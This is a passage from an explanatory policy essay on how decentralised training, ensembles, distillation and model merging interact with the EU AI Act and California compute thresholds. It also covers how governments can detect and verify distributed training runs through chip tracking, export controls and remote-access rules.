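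California's law leaves a similar question open. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says the law covers a developer that has trained or is training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If ten firms each do a tenth of the work, this definition doesn't settle whether all of them trained the model or only the one that organised the run. The law also has a revenue test, set at 500 million dollars, which counts affiliates together, so a company can't avoid it by dividing itself into subsidiaries. But ten unrelated firms could together pass the compute threshold while each stays below the revenue threshold.

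### Ten models that vote

The European guidelines have a rule for combining models' parameters, but none for ensembles, which combine only the models' answers. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, so ten such runs seem to produce ten models, each with its own compute total. The Commission could argue that an ensemble is one model, because it interprets "model" broadly and counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. But it would have to explain why ten sets of parameters that were never combined are a single model. SB 53 also starts from a model's original training run and has no obvious way to add up the compute from several runs.

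Each owner is the provider of its own model. A company that puts all ten models behind one chatbot is the provider of an AI system and has separate duties under the act. If none of the ten models exceeds the compute threshold by itself, nobody has the duties that come with systemic risk.

Avoiding the threshold this way is expensive. Ten members trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP each would use nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Under the assumptions in the section on ensembles (an exponent of 0.154, and a 20 per cent reduction in reducible loss from unlimited members), they would perform about as well as one model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner would therefore pay for about 2.8 times as much training compute as that single model needs, and would also have to run ten models for every answer.

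Distillation avoids the last of these drawbacks, and the guidelines treat it more leniently because they don't count the compute used to train the models that the new one learns from. They count the compute used to generate the training text only if the text isn't publicly accessible. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with eight 300-million-parameter models and a student, about three-fifths of all the compute went into training the eight, and none of that would count towards the student's total. New York's 2025 text had a distillation rule, but it applied only if the original model was above the threshold, so it wouldn't have covered a student trained from ten models below the threshold.

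### Specialists merged into one model

The guidelines state explicitly that a merged model's total includes the compute used to produce both the merged or averaged parameters and any existing parameters used as a starting point.

Branch-Train-MiX shows the effect. Its seed, Llama 2 7B, took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the EU's lower line of 10²³. Training the specialists and then the combined network brings the total to about 1.1 × 10²³, just above it. (At this lower line, the guidelines count only compute that directly updated the parameters, but all three stages did.)

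SB 53's definition doesn't mention merging. Specialists trained from one seed model are fine-tuned versions of it, and merging them looks like a material modification, so the most natural reading also adds up the compute from all of these steps. The definition would be harder to apply to a merge of models with entirely separate origins, but averaging the parameters of such models rarely works.

In Europe, it is harder to determine who is responsible when the seed came from somebody else. The guidelines normally treat a person who modifies another developer's model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. In the main FlexOlmo test, each specialist trained on 5 per cent as many tokens as the public model, but together they trained on more than a third as many. The guidelines don't specify whether a person who merges the specialists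 must count all their training as one modification.

The one-third rule can also leave a model above the line without a clear provider. Suppose a group downloads an open model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and merges it with specialists that took another 2 × 10²⁴:

- Total compute behind the merged model: 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the line for systemic risk
- The group's share relative to the original: 2/9, or 22 per cent, below a third

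The group doesn't meet the test for a new provider, and the original developer took no part in the merger. The Commission could still hold the group responsible, because the test is only indicative and the underlying criterion is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. Oddly, the group would meet the test if it could not know or estimate the original compute, because the limit would then be a third of 10²³ FLOP, which the group has far exceeded.

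California's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, set a fixed threshold for changes to an existing model. It would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Ball's case against thresholds

Soon after that veto, the AI policy writer Dean Ball set out the best-known version of the argument that splitting training weakens thresholds, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Ball points out that customers can see from such a rule exactly how to avoid it. They can divide a training run among several data centres, perhaps as few as three or four, and stay below the limit at each one.

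Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and agree that low-communication methods make it much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP is still about 50 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, so a customer who split a run four ways would need a lot of hardware at every site. If each site had only one server of eight H100s, the full 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 3,700 sites running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, not counting any efficiency lost by splitting the work.

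Ball doubted such a run would ever be possible. He said it was unknown whether data centres with different owners could train a model together, how far apart they could be, and whether they could use different chips. Runs by Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Google have since shown that all of this can work, but none came close to 10²⁶ FLOP.

His argument is strong against limits that apply to each facility, but weaker against the European and Californian rules, which count the total operations used to train a model. Dividing 10²⁶ operations among a thousand sites doesn't change that total, though it may hide it from the authorities.

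Ball's other objections apply to centralised training too. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including small ones. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have meanwhile become just as capable. Reasoning models also perform better when they have more time to compute an answer, which training compute doesn't measure.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so, although the AI Act lets it change the number without a new law. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of risk.

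### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But a developer can easily estimate compute before training starts, while a test of abilities needs a finished model. Ball also thinks thresholds are adequate for a temporary purpose, such as making sure the few largest companies talk to the government.

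Lawmakers can then add a second test:

- The AI Act adds capability. A provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.
- SB 53 adds revenue, which spares small companies most of the duties.
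- SB 1047 would have added a training cost of more than 100 million dollars. As computing gets cheaper, it takes more of it to reach that cost, so the threshold would have risen without a new law.

Revenue is a poor test for pooled training, because a group of small participants could build a large model together. California's legislature recognised part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

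A capability test suits pooled training better than a compute threshold does, because the result doesn't depend on how many sites took part or how often they synchronised. It could also cover a distilled model whose counted compute is low. The Commission would still need to treat a voting ensemble as one model before designating it, and would need a provider to carry out the duties.

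## Detecting and verifying training spread over many sites

A compute threshold works only if a government can find out who is training large models and check the totals they report. Both were fairly easy while every large run needed a large building. Both become harder when training is spread over many sites, and how much harder depends on whether one company owns all the sites or many people each own a few machines.

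### Why computing power looked easy to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing power with the other things that go into an AI model, such as data and algorithms. They conclude that it is the easiest to regulate because it has four properties:

- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. By one estimate they cite, only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
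- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms, once published, are free for anyone to copy.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed.
- Supply chain concentration: one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds. NVIDIA has over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

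A finished model is much harder to control because it can be stolen and copies of it can run on relatively little hardware. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments need to watch training as well as use.

They also recommend limits on this kind of oversight, for instance that governments should leave small-scale computing alone. This exemption carries little risk as long as small machines can't contribute to large models. Decentralised training makes the exemption harder to justify, because a government that ignores every small machine may also miss a large training run spread across them.

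### One company with several sites

When a company trains a model across several of its own data centres, three of the four properties hardly change. The company can still switch the chips off, its records still show how many it used, and it buys them from the same few suppliers. Only detectability is in doubt, and Transformer makes the case that fears about it are overstated. The article draws on interviews with Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who also worked on Sastry and colleagues' paper:

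- Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together.
- Governments can follow these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up.
- Companies that rent out chips already record how much each customer uses and how much data it sends. By sharing this information, they could catch a customer who splits a run among them.
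- Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and joining the sites would take fibre construction that is easy to notice.

A Harvard-led team started from a commercial list of 675 possible large data centres in the United States and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The confirmed sites had a median capacity of 36 megawatts, so this method can find sites far smaller than the gigawatt campuses now under construction. But the images don't show what the chips inside are doing. The team even had to estimate electricity use from each site's capacity, because nobody officially counts it.

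Transformer's argument about fibre is weaker because it applies to companies that synchronise their sites at every step, while a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can often use existing links. Chip purchases and rental records are better evidence, since they don't depend on how often the sites communicate.

### Many owners

Pooled hardware weakens all four properties, though by different amounts.

Satellite images would not reveal a participant in Covenant-72B, who needed only one server. The pooled runs so far have still been easy to find, because a project that recruits strangers has to tell them what it is training and how to join. A closed group would not have to tell outsiders any of this.

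The coordinator of a pooled run can also add up the compute, much as a company can. Excluding people is harder. Each owner controls only their own machines, so a government has to reach either the coordinator or every owner separately.

The supply chain gives governments more control over the data-centre chips that Covenant-72B needed than over the gaming cards that Pluralis accepted or the Macs that Miahi used for reinforcement learning. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean only data-centre chips, but Kryś and colleagues point out that an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory can run a 671-billion-parameter model.

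### Three concerns and two benefits

Kryś and colleagues, who wrote the most direct analysis of what these methods mean for governments, raise three concerns.

Compute structuring here means splitting a training run among several cloud providers. The providers might notice this from how much data the customer sends and where it goes, but they would have to compare their records. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought that schemes to make providers check their customers were developing too slowly. They also cite Seferis and Fist, who consider detection likely to be feasible.

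Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simulator to estimate that groups of chips, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, could together pass the existing compute thresholds. The cost would rise steeply, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond the scales anyone has tested.

Another concern is proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to more people. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if companies stopped publishing open models, because people who could no longer download a model might train one together instead. They propose judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. Governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. The case for intervention is currently weak by that test, because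 Covenant-72B is roughly level with a model that Meta released in 2023.

The remaining concern is that nobody may be able to shut such a system down. Nobody can take back an open model once it is released, but running one for large numbers of users takes an expensive cluster, which a government can find and close. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly and replace any that leave, so there might be no cluster to close and nobody to hold responsible.

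Kryś and colleagues label this last possibility speculative in their slides, and the runs so far support that assessment. Covenant AI, Pluralis and Prime Intellect each controlled an essential part of their own runs, so an order to the company responsible would have stopped any of them, although participants who already had a copy of the model could have kept it.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They acknowledge that it could protect privacy, because the owners of conversations, car data or CCTV recordings could train models on this data without handing it over. The data could also stay in its own country, which might make it easier for states to cooperate. FlexOlmo already shows on a modest scale that separate owners can contribute this way.

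The other benefit is competition, since cheap, collectively owned models would make people and countries less dependent on a few AI companies. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful method and afford more chips. Fast memory alone often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. For the same reason, they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

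### Tools for finding and counting chips

Most proposals now focus on the chips or on people who know about them, because the size of a building reveals less than it used to.

| Tool | What it provides | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | How many chips each buyer received | Few sellers, who keep accurate records |
| Chip registry | Who has each chip, including after a resale | Owners who report every transfer |
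| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that can prove their identity and stay connected |
| Time-limited licence | A way to stop a chip if its owner breaks the rules | Secure hardware and an authority that renews licences |
| Inspection | What a site actually contains | Legal access and knowing where to look |
| Whistleblower protection | What insiders know | Staff who are willing to come forward |

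Tools that track individual chips work equally well whether the chips are together or far apart. A registry may even work better against split training, because a split run needs more hardware than a conventional one. Rahman considers chip tracking and whistleblower programmes among the most effective measures, and recommends that rules for registering clusters count memory as well as speed. Counting memory makes sense because every DiLoCo worker has to hold the whole model.

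Location verification has made the most progress. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* explains that GPS is a poor basis for it, because people can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them. Instead, a server at a known place can send a message to the chip and time the reply. Data travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the area.

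Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking was not feasible at scale, would create a new target for hackers, and would impose most of its cost on honest companies. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed requirements untested and potentially infeasible.

The doubts about feasibility have since weakened. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports mandatory tracking, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Then, on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. (Neoclouds are companies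 that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and the company also plans to inspect sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By Epoch AI's count, 100,000 GPUs is on the order of one per cent of the world's AI chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects operating data and sends it to NVIDIA, and the two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. NVIDIA has not said when it will start requiring foreign neoclouds to use the software, and the number of chips covered doesn't show how well it catches smuggling.

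Hoefer also objected that even better technology for locating chips wouldn't show who is using them. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The locations of two chips also don't show whether they are training the same model.

### What the law required in late 2026

Most of these tools were not yet law in the United States, though some were close. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some mechanism against diversion, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress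 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the latest one.

The act would let the government find out where chips are, but not disable them. Foster says he will propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

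Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would forbid employers to punish whistleblowers who report illegal exports and would pay those whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and the House still had to vote.

Both bills deal with exports, so neither would give the US government information about training runs inside the United States. A general chip registry is still a proposal, although Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

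### Limits on connections and limits on numbers

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both its computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The data limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rate of NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA responded with the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so Chinese customers could buy it without a licence. NVIDIA later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

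In October 2023, the US government dropped the bandwidth limit. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. For an A100 or an A800 this comes to

312 × 16 = 4,992

and the limit was 4,800, so both chips now needed a licence. A further limit took account of the chip's area, so that sellers couldn't escape the rule by making smaller chips.

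Low-communication training gives another reason to prefer the newer rule. The A800's bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second (3,200 Gbps), while Streaming DiLoCo needed at most 5 Gbps between workers in simulations. A limit would have to be hundreds of times stricter than the 2022 limit to interfere with those exchanges. A bandwidth limit on chips mainly slows the work inside each worker, so Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could target networking equipment inside servers, along with memory speed. Of the options Sastry and colleagues list, low-communication training most weakens the proposal to cap the size of training runs by restricting how chips connect.

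Limits on the number of chips remain more effective. Low-communication methods let a country or company combine chips it already has in different places, but they don't add chips or reduce the number a training run needs.

Such limits depend on customs officers and sellers to prevent the chips from being diverted. According to Mangalorean, the office of the senator who introduced the whistleblower bill says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. NVIDIA calls the known diversion insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity.

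### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 rules also left a gap. Companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, now argues that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

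A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, counts computing power across sites, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The total includes "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads.

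An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the compute of Covenant-72B, but a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The new rule therefore deals much better with split training than President Biden's executive order did, though only for customers from the listed countries. It also introduces some of the customer checks that Kryś and colleagues found lacking. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. But these checks mainly concern the customer's identity. If that raises no suspicion, the checks may reveal little about what the customer trains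 or whether it also rents chips elsewhere.

The rule's legal basis may still change. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such rentals (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

### What a slowdown would have to verify

Export controls restrict who can use chips. Countries or companies that agreed to slow AI development would also have to show one another how they were using their chips.

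Rahman summarises two detailed proposals from 2025. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide, along with fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, and monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. All four pooled pre-training runs compared earlier, from Pluralis-8B to Covenant-72B, would fall in the monitored range. Baker and colleagues recommend ways to verify limits on compute, audit large runs and enforce bans on certain kinds of work.

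Any plan to pace development would need to establish several things:

- How many chips each party has. Purchase records and a registry can help, and the small number of manufacturers makes it possible to compare the declared total with what the factories produced.
- How long the chips ran. Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations, so a count on one day is not enough.
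- What the chips computed. The same hardware can train a model or answer users' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because most of its workers also just generate text.
- Which sites worked on the same model. A limit on FLOP per model requires inspectors to add up the work of every site that contributed, including any specialists merged later.

If a company trains a model across several of its own sites, inspectors could ask its management for all of these records. In a pooled run, inspectors would depend on the coordinator, and participants could leave before anyone had checked their machines. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring that reveals what kind of work the chips do while keeping the details private, and controls that let a risky run start only if several parties agree. They caution that some of the tools in their paper still need fundamental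 research.

Even complete records of chip use would not capture all progress, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute. An agreement that limited only compute would therefore slow development less than someone reading those records would expect.

The choice of limit also affects how much split training matters. If an agreement capped the total compute that each company or country could use, inspectors would only have to find all the chips and measure their use, without working out which sites had trained together. But such a cap would also restrict the compute available for serving users, unless inspectors could reliably distinguish serving from training.
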